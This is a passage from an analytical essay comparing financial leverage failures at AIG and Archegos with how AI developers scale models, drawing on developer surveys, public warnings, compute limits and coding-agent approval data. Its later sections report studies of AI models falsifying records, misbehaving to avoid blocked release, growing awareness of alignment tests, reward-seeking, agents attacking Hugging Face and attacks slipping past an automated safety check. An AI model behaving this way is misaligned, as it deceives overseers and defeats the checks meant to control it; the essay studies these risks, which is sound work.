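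Another part of AIG was also betting on mortgages. It lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurers, took cash as security, and invested much of that cash in mortgage-related assets, a practice it expanded after 2005. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back at short notice, and on 15 September 2008 alone AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson put the losses from this business at $21 billion or more, compared with more than $30 billion from the swaps. Both bets exposed AIG to demands for cash before the investments had time to recover.

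### Archegos and Credit Suisse, 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The people whose judgement matters most here worked at Credit Suisse, one of the banks that financed Archegos. They decided how much leverage to allow it, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which lawyers prepared for a special committee of the bank's directors, reconstructs these decisions from more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records.

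Archegos mostly used swaps, which paid it the gains on a stock and charged it for the losses without requiring it to own the stock. In return, it deposited collateral, called margin, with the bank. At a margin of 20 per cent, each dollar deposited supports five dollars of stock. In 2019 Archegos asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on the swaps from about 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent, so each dollar supported more than thirteen dollars of stock.

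There was a case for this. At the time, the swaps were mainly bets that stocks would fall, which partly offset the ordinary shares Archegos held at the bank. Credit Suisse's analysis suggested that Archegos's total margin was almost three times what the bank would lose in a severe market crash. The bank was also reassured by its right to end the swaps on any day and to ask for more margin.

In 2020 Archegos switched to betting that stocks would rise, so the offset disappeared, but the low margin stayed. The margin even shrank relative to the stocks' value as prices rose, because Credit Suisse fixed it in dollars at the start of each swap. If a $100 stock with $7.50 of margin rose to $127, the margin covered only 5.9 per cent of the stock's value, which was the average on the swaps by September 2020. The bank also paid Archegos its gains, nearly $1.13 billion in the last three months of the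 year.

The bank's own measurements showed the danger. It had set a limit of $20 million on one estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted, and in August 2020 that estimate was close to $530 million. Another estimate, which assumed a market crash, was $828 million in July, against a limit of $250 million. The staff who dealt with Archegos argued for testing it against a milder scenario called "Bad Week", and the risk department agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. Early in 2021 the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised both limits.

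In February 2021, a software team calculated that the rules for Archegos's ordinary share account would require another $3 billion of margin if Credit Suisse applied them to the swaps. The manager who received this figure asked for a more lenient proposal, which came to about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored it. On 8 March, a committee of senior managers allowed a little more time and decided that, if nothing happened, the bank would ask for $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid $2.4 billion of spare collateral back to Archegos.

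The prices of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply the following week. On 25 March the bank demanded more than $2.8 billion, which Archegos no longer had. Archegos told its banks that it held $120 billion in positions with $9 to $10 billion of capital, and asked them to wait while it sold slowly. They refused, presumably because each would do better by selling before the others.

The bank's right to ask for more margin looks like a good example of an illusion of control. The special committee called the bank's contractual protections "illusory" because the business seemed to have no intention of using them, for fear of upsetting the client. When the risk department supported a temporary exception for Archegos in late 2020, it cited the right to change the margin daily. But it also warned that a sudden increase could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship", which was a reason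 the bank could not use that right.

A right gives a bank control only to the extent that the bank is willing to use it. Suppose a margin call would have saved $3 billion, but there was only a one in ten chance that staff would make it in time. The right was then worth $300 million on average, and anyone who assumed the bank would use it overvalued it tenfold. Staff who never meant to use the right were not overestimating it, and may have mentioned it because it helped them get approval. The people who approved the exceptions without knowing the client were the most likely to have been misled.

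This case depends less on hindsight than the other two, because employees recorded the breaches and warnings before the default. The bank had some excuse, since it had changed the formula behind one of its estimates in January 2020 and staff did not trust the new numbers. Archegos also probably misled the bank about the size of its positions elsewhere. But by February 2021 the analyst who covered Archegos had told superiors that it might hold the same stocks at other banks, and that margin increases there could force it to sell.

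### Other explanations for the collapses

Leverage alone explains much of the damage. A firm with leverage of 25 fails if its assets lose 4 per cent, whereas a firm with leverage of 2 can survive any loss below 50 per cent. The same small misjudgement can therefore bankrupt one firm and barely affect the other, so the size of a collapse is a poor measure of how wrong the managers were. The managers did have to be confident to choose such high leverage, though. A large majority of the hedge funds that reported to American regulators had leverage below 2 to 1.

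Incentives explain some of these cases better than others. LTCM's managers could earn higher fees by raising the return on each dollar of capital, but they also had their own money in the fund and lost most of it. People who knowingly gamble with other people's money don't usually risk so much of their own. AIG's Financial Products division paid bonuses at the end of each year, long before anyone could know how the swaps would turn out, and Cassano sometimes earned twice as much as AIG's chief executive.

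Incentives may explain more of what happened at Credit Suisse than misjudgement does. When the risk department suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". But keeping a client regardless of the potential loss made little sense for the bank as a whole. In March 2020 it had lost $214 million on Malachite, another hedge fund, which had brought in only $6.9 million in revenue over the whole relationship.

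Competition also had some influence in all three cases. Banks had loosened their collateral terms to win business from hedge funds such as LTCM, and Archegos got its lower margin partly by pointing to a better offer from another bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that when AIG slowed its sales of CDO swaps, Wall Street firms began to keep more of the risk themselves and went on making CDOs. AIG's restraint therefore did little for the financial system, though AIG itself would have been safer if it had stopped a year earlier.

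Faulty models are harder to separate from an illusion of control as an explanation. LTCM's managers could have overrated their ability to sell because they trusted calculations based on calm years, without wishing to feel in charge. The Working Group found similar weaknesses in the models of LTCM's lenders, who had no control over its trades, which counts against an explanation based on being in control. AIG's error looks more like overprecision (being too sure of an estimate) combined with a failure to ask who could demand cash and when.

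None of the inquiries measured how much control anyone felt they had, and investigators chose these firms because they had failed. Suppose that 60 of 100 firms have overconfident managers and 40 have cautious ones, and that a tenth of each group collapses. Six of the ten collapses will then involve overconfident managers, although overconfidence made no difference. Learning whether overconfidence matters would require examining the surviving firms just as closely.

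AIG allows a partial comparison within one company. Its managers were equally relaxed about $379 billion of swaps on corporate loans and ordinary mortgages, sold mostly to European banks. In 2008 these swaps lost only about 0.1 per cent of the amount insured. Someone who studied only this larger portfolio might have praised the managers' judgement.

The banks that dealt with Archegos allow a better comparison, because they all faced the same client in the same week. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Competition for the client affected all the banks, so it cannot fully explain the difference. Credit Suisse's own choices probably explain it, though some of the other banks may have sold their Archegos-related holdings faster.

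### How scaling AI compares with borrowing

Of the ways to scale AI autonomy, wider deployment most resembles financial leverage. LTCM thought that holding positions in many markets made it safer, but the positions lost money together. Copies of an AI model can also fail together, because they share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 businesses each run a copy, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses will have one, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If the only possible cause is a hidden flaw that would affect every copy, there is a 99 per cent chance that no business has a failure and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

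The expected number of failures is ten either way. But with a shared flaw, the developer will probably see a year with no failures and may conclude that its safeguards work. Real deployments presumably fall in between, since businesses use the same model for different tasks and add their own protections.

Autonomy, like leverage, is easier to raise than to lower. The company in the earlier example let its agents do ten times as much without adding reviewers. To go back to checking half of all actions with the same reviewers, it would have to stop 90 per cent of the agents' work. By then its customers might have nobody left who could do that work.

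No lender would force the company to make this cut, and the cost would give it a reason to delay, just as Credit Suisse kept putting off a demand that might have lost it a client. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but pausing training is easier than withdrawing a product because it lets customers keep what they already have.

The comparison is weakest for training compute. Borrowing changes how much a firm loses when a bond falls in price without changing the bond itself, whereas training with ten times the compute produces a different model, and no formula like (L − 1)x gives the extra harm it might do. Developers can also train a model and then decide not to release it, an option LTCM lacked, although this only helps if the model does no harm inside the company.

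AI developers do not face margin calls over the safety of their systems. This is partly an advantage, because a developer that finds a problem can withdraw a system gradually, and the withdrawal does not by itself make the remaining systems more dangerous, as forced sales did to LTCM's remaining positions. But because nobody demands an immediate response, a developer can also leave a problem alone for much longer than a fund could.

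The risk of an AI system also has no daily market price. LTCM valued its positions at market prices, so its managers knew they were in trouble well before the capital ran out. The reviewers in the earlier example had no such warning, because their daily count of harmful actions stayed the same after the expansion.

Finally, money can repair most of the harm from a financial collapse. Fourteen firms kept LTCM going with $3.6 billion. No payment can reverse a death that an AI system contributed to or the theft of a dangerous model, and the developer may not have insurance or enough capital to compensate everyone affected. Developers therefore need to learn as much as they can from small failures. Credit Suisse had that chance with Malachite, whose margin was also fixed at the start and whose losses far exceeded the bank's limits. The bank investigated and set up the committee that later discussed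 Archegos, but still made several of the same mistakes within a year.

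## What AI developers say about risk and control in surveys, interviews and testimony

Shopkeepers, currency traders and bankers differ from AI developers in many ways, so it makes sense to ask developers themselves. Researchers have interviewed developers about the risks that worry them, and have compared programmers' beliefs about AI tools with the tools' actual effects. Since July 2026, the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that AI could escape human control. These statements are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because the people making them don't sound as if they have an illusion of control.

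### How 35 developers at IBM ranked their risks

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers for about an hour each. All were building AI agents, for uses such as customer support, and had already worked on reducing the agents' risks. Each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product, then ranked five randomly chosen relevant risks by how important they were to address and explained the order.

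Fourteen of the 35 said their ranking depended partly on how robust they thought their system was. They tended to rank the risk lower when they trusted the system's model, tools and design. One developer worried less about agents making up calls to software tools because the team had adopted a standard method of getting agents to reason between actions and, the developer said, its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

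The hypothesis predicts this, since people who feel in control of a risk should worry about it less. But good safeguards do reduce risk, so a sensible developer would also worry less when they are in place. Lee and colleagues report that developers based their trust on the available evidence, but did not measure how often the agents failed, so we don't know whether the trust was justified. A developer may also rank a risk fifth and still think it serious, so a ranking is not an estimate of risk.

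Other answers count against the hypothesis, because people with a strong illusion of control would presumably not give them. Developers gave a risk higher priority when they didn't fully understand how to reduce it. One ranked leaks of confidential data highly because an agent could leak data in many unpredictable ways and the remedy was "not fully understood yet". Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards ran on language models. One said that the constraints on their agent "are not really constraints", and another called their disclaimer "a crappy solution".

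These answers are mainly evidence against the claim that developers overrate their control. They fit the claim that feeling in control makes a risk look smaller, because the developers worried most where they felt least in control.

Developers also ranked risks lower when the remedy looked easy. That could be a mistake, because a day's work that prevents eight incidents a year is a better use of time than a month's work that prevents three. An easy remedy also does nothing until somebody applies it, as Credit Suisse found when it failed to make margin calls it could have made on any day. The developers may only have meant that easy problems didn't worry them, and may have fixed those problems promptly.

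Much of what held back safety work was practical or organisational, rather than a misjudgement of risk. More accurate risk estimates would not have given the developers more time or authority. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, 12 said safeguards made the agent perform worse, and 9 were short of time. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed to be somebody else's job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory questions to the organisation.

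The study covered one company, and because it recruited people who had worked on risks, its participants were probably more careful than most developers. They were also building products on top of existing models, so their answers are more informative about autonomy than about training compute. Seven of them had reduced risk by requiring a person to approve or revise what the agent did, which shows that they treated autonomy as something they could reduce. One said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less valuable the agent becomes.

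### Surveys of researchers, the public and technical workers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is old for this field, and its estimates are rough because the answers changed so much with the wording. It also asked about AI in general, so it shows little about how much developers trust their own safeguards.

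The public seems to worry about different things from developers. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, published in 2023, in which jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI. The IBM developers did not treat either as central, although agents may replace workers and often need access to personal data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the developers' ways of identifying risks centred on the product, so harms to society at large rarely came up, even though the developers were probably aware of them. Developers can therefore underweight a risk without having an illusion of control.

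METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the benefits of AI rather than its dangers. It asked how much more valuable AI tools made their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about an earlier trial in which programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. The staff may also do different work or have given the trial too much weight. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the figures may not represent technical workers in general.

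### Programmers' estimates compared with a stopwatch

The earlier trial tested whether people can judge the effect of a tool they use every day. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI.

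The programmers forecast beforehand that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, and after the study they thought it had shortened them by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

Unlike people who press a button on every trial, these programmers had plenty of tasks without AI for comparison. But a typical programmer did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If task times vary by about an hour around their average, chance alone will make the two averages differ by more than half an hour about a third of the time. The true slowdown was only about 20 minutes per task, so one programmer could hardly have noticed it.

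Noise explains why the programmers did not correct their optimism, but not why they were optimistic to begin with. The formula for people with partial control, J = wC + (1 − w)m, gives an idea of how little they learned. If AI's actual benefit was C = −19 per cent, the benefit they expected was m = 24, and the benefit they reported was J = 20, then

w = (24 − 20) / (24 + 19) ≈ 0.09.

They gave their own experience a weight of only about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent used earlier for a manager with poor feedback. They were better at comparing tasks, since AI did not slow them down on the ones where they had forecast the largest savings. An AI developer might likewise know which of its safeguards is best and still overrate all of them.

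However, feeling in control probably didn't cause the programmers' error. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent, so these outsiders were further off than the programmers. A common belief that AI tools save time would explain why both the programmers and the outsiders were wrong. The trial also measured speed, and people may judge danger differently.

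The slowdown found in the first trial no longer holds. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers. According to METR (2026), AI cut task times by 18 per cent for the ten who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the 47 new recruits (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR's February 2026 progress report concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially.

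Models have improved since early 2025. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the company's older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours. The programmers of early 2025 were wrong about the tools they had, but a similar forecast might have been right a year later. AI developers could make the opposite mistake by trusting a safeguard's measured success rate after models have become better at getting around it.

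### Warnings from people who keep scaling

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The statement soon had more than 1,300 signatures. According to Willison, an AI blogger, the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Pachocki of OpenAI.

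The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) describes its language as careful and slightly vague. People with quite different estimates of the danger could therefore sign it.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with human lives. Days later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that this did not mean stopping.

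Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported this within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack shows that it had given the danger some weight.

These statements rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that developers scale because they see no serious danger. Pachocki even includes OpenAI among the labs that have not solved the problem. But the warnings are mostly about the whole industry and the near future. The words "for much longer" imply that scaling at full speed was still acceptable, and Amodei put the danger six months to a year away. A developer can fear next year's models and still trust this year's safeguards too much, and the decision to scale depends on the safeguards in place now.

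### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four companies' representatives could give a number.

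"I don't know" may be an honest answer, and it is better than false precision. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. If a 1 per cent risk is unacceptable, a company has to judge whether the risk is lower than that before it trains the model, so the percentage matters. Experience alone can't settle this, because each trial would itself risk disaster. A company would need about 300 safe, independent trials to be reasonably sure that the risk per trial was below 1 per cent. If the risk were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many trials without a disaster.

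The answers may also be weak evidence of what the people who decide on scaling believe. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Dwyer heads policy development and operations, and the witnesses from Google and Meta also worked on policy. Only Anthropic planned to send someone from its technical staff, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

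Former employees of AI companies gave estimates of the risk. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the industry was at unusually high risk of "mistakenly thinking that it has solved the problem". He pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they would behave as intended.

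Kokotajlo was describing something very close to an illusion of control, and all three had seen AI companies from the inside. But people who think their employer is reckless are more likely to leave, and then more likely to testify about it. If half of a company's staff think the risk is 10 per cent and half think it is 50, and mainly the second half leave, former staff will sound far more alarmed than current staff even though working there changed nobody's mind. The difference between the two groups therefore cannot show which is right. This selection effect applies less to Turner, who left over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

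### Why companies might warn of a danger and keep adding to it

The companies' own employees give competition as the explanation. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if everyone races, 9.5 per cent if it alone slows down, and 4 per cent if everyone slows down. It could sign the letter and release a new model on the same day without contradicting itself. It would be claiming very little control over the outcome, the opposite of an illusion of control.

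But half a percentage point is a lot if the catastrophe would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a company that slowed down alone would save 40 million lives on average. A company that accepted those figures and raced anyway would be putting its own position ahead of those lives. The people who run AI companies presumably don't think they are doing that. They may think that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, or that the world is safer with their company in the lead.

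The belief that one's own company is the safest can turn pessimism about AI into a reason to scale. Suppose five companies are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. Each of them believes that its own risk is 2 per cent and that the others' is 8. If it drops out, it thinks the risk will be 8 per cent. If it stays in, it thinks the risk will be

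0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 per cent,

so staying seems to make the world safer by 1.2 percentage points. In fact the risk is 5 per cent either way, or higher if an extra competitor makes the others hurry. All five companies can reason like this, and all five can honestly say that AI is dangerous.

This version of the hypothesis is the most compatible with the public warnings, but there is little direct evidence for it, and Pachocki's remark that no lab has solved the problem counts against it. Researchers could test it by giving employees of several companies written descriptions of each company's safeguards, half of them with the company names removed. If employees rated their own company's safeguards much more highly when they could see the name, loyalty would be affecting their judgement. Employees might recognise their own company's safeguards without the name, so the test would work best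 with people who don't work on safety.

The warnings may also be good for business. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had political goals ahead of the midterm elections. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from present harms such as the use of AI in war.

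Companies that already face sudden restrictions might also want regulation because it would be more predictable, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. According to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. So far the calls for regulation have placed little burden on the companies, since the agreement that President Trump signed in September set out only voluntary steps.

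Self-interest cannot explain everything, though. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, longer than the share sale or the midterms can explain. OpenAI presumably lost time by pausing training, and Coxon gave up a job. Warnings can also be sincere even when they are useful to a company. Internal forecasts would help show whether they are sincere, because a company that used the danger mainly for publicity would give lower figures in private. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, also asked the companies which guardrail they would resist the hardest (New York City Public Advocate, 2026). A company that supports only rules it already follows, or rules that would mainly hold back its rivals, has not shown much concern about the danger.

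Finally, people may believe in the danger and still give it too little weight in each decision. Suppose a company's leaders think its models have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and the leaders will make 100 decisions about training and release in that time. If the risk is spread evenly, each decision adds only about 0.1 per cent. A manager who rounds this down to zero will approve all 100 without ever taking the 10 per cent into account. The drawbacks of delay, by contrast, are visible every time. The IBM developers described something similar when they weighed the abstract benefits of safeguards against tangible engineering costs.

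The company's records could show whether this happens. If the leaders' overall estimate never appears in the papers for a release, or if changing it from 1 per cent to 10 per cent would not change the decision, they are not using it. In a stricter test, two groups of managers would review the same proposed release, and one group would also see the cumulative risk of the whole programme. If that group approved the release less often, the usual papers left out something the managers cared about. If both groups approved it equally often, the managers may have accepted the risk knowingly, or they may be insensitive to probabilities, as March and Shapira found with other executives.

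The explanations that best fit the public statements are competition and each company's belief that it is the safest. The two may reinforce each other, since a company has more reason to fear losing to a rival it considers careless. If these explanations are right, most companies would be expected to slow down once they could verify that their rivals had, whereas a company whose warnings were mainly publicity would look for reasons to continue.

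Outsiders will struggle to run most of these tests without the companies' help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against that evidence. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

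## What the record of AI deployments shows about control in practice

Surveys and testimony show how much control developers think they have, but their actual control should be visible in what happened after they trained a stronger model, gave an agent more freedom or released a product to more people. The useful facts in each case are what the developer expected, what happened, and whether the developer could undo the change.

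Being able to turn a setting back is worth less if a problem takes a long time to come to light. Suppose a change does harm at a steady rate of h per day, people need D days to notice it, and the developer then needs R days to undo the change. The total harm is

H = h(D + R).

If nobody notices the problem for 90 days, a developer that can withdraw its model in one day does only 6 per cent less harm than one that needs a week. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the withdrawal, such as the use of stolen data.

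### What a limit on compute would limit

Compute used to look like a good guide to what a model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because scaling laws (formulas fitted to earlier runs) roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be.

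The prediction became less reliable in 2024. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their companies' newest and largest models had fallen short of expectations. Developers had scaled up those models mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then put more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make its successful answers more likely. Dario Amodei, quoted in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, said that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit".

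In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not register reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

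| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train models or format the test, and that a limit might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

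Limits on compute itself have a similar weakness. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. If better methods tripled what a developer gets from the same compute each year, then after about two years a developer could stay within a limit of 10^26 operations and train a model that would once have needed 10^27.

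In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, which may have needed several times more. Nesov also guessed that the methods introduced in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute.

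Developers know which algorithms they use, so none of this means that they misjudge their own training runs. It matters more when a company or government expects to slow AI down by limiting compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said compute could be "a critical lever" for this because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. But a limit on compute could be easy to verify and still have little effect. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting a company's total compute would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, whereas limiting only the size of each training run would not.

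Kaplan seems to disagree with Pachocki, who credits compute with most of the progress, though each has seen their own company's records. They could both be right if researchers needed large experiments to discover most of the better algorithms. In any case, nobody can be very sure how much a given limit on compute would slow progress.

Developers can keep a finished model unreleased or postpone a training run, as Anthropic has done with one it now plans for January 2027. But they can't take back a better training method once their staff and rivals know about it.

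### Traits that nobody chose

Training can also change a model in ways that the developer did not intend. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

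ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers that training reinforces, even if the trait itself earns nothing. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. Of these, 60 per cent are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Training makes correct answers 10 per cent more likely and wrong ones 10 per cent less likely. The share of answers that agree with the user becomes

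0.5 × (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.51.

The developer rewarded only correctness, but one training step has still made the model slightly more agreeable, and a training run has many steps. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small model on arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy. The equation closely matched how the influence of wrong hints on the model's answers changed during training.

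Larger models also pick up unintended traits. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable and included no alignment tests. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2 per cent at the start of this stage to 20.6 per cent by the end.

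OpenAI could only partly undo such changes afterwards. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it did so 95.2 per cent of the time before safety training and 0.7 per cent afterwards. It also wrote much less about how someone might check or score its work. In another test, where the model learns that a high score would block its release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent between capability training and release. Even the improvement in the first test is hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

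Researchers are beginning to measure which features of training lead models to look for whatever earns reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a way to attribute changes in a trait to different training pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. If they are right, a developer could make reward-seeking more common by adding new kinds of tasks, even without increasing compute.

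The evidence for reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 from a single training run increasingly favored whatever they expected the grader to reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's, or the effect may depend on a factor nobody has identified. Either way, a developer can't assume that a trait will or won't appear.

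### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless they switched this off. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's measurements, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

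Experienced users may have replaced one kind of oversight with another, by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety, because a user may interrupt only to add a detail. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's article, notes that some users may only have been adjusting the product to their taste as they got to know it.

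The article concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It bases this partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But this estimate doesn't measure the damage the model might do while working on them.

Asking users for fewer approvals reduces oversight only if their reviews were catching problems. Users approved 93 per cent of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone do not prove that users were careless, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

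Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

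Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of these, or about 5 per cent. They did even worse on the commands the check missed than on the rest. With the automated check alone, an agent could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands as with the testers alone before more of them got through.

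These testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, because nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in longer, uninterrupted sessions. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain after substantial correction for these biases. A user who believed that approving each command kept them safe had far less control than they thought, although Anthropic did not ask the testers how safe they felt.

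In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. This gave the agent more autonomy and, on these figures, probably gave people more actual control too. Auto mode's safety check still missed 7 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, but manual approval caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

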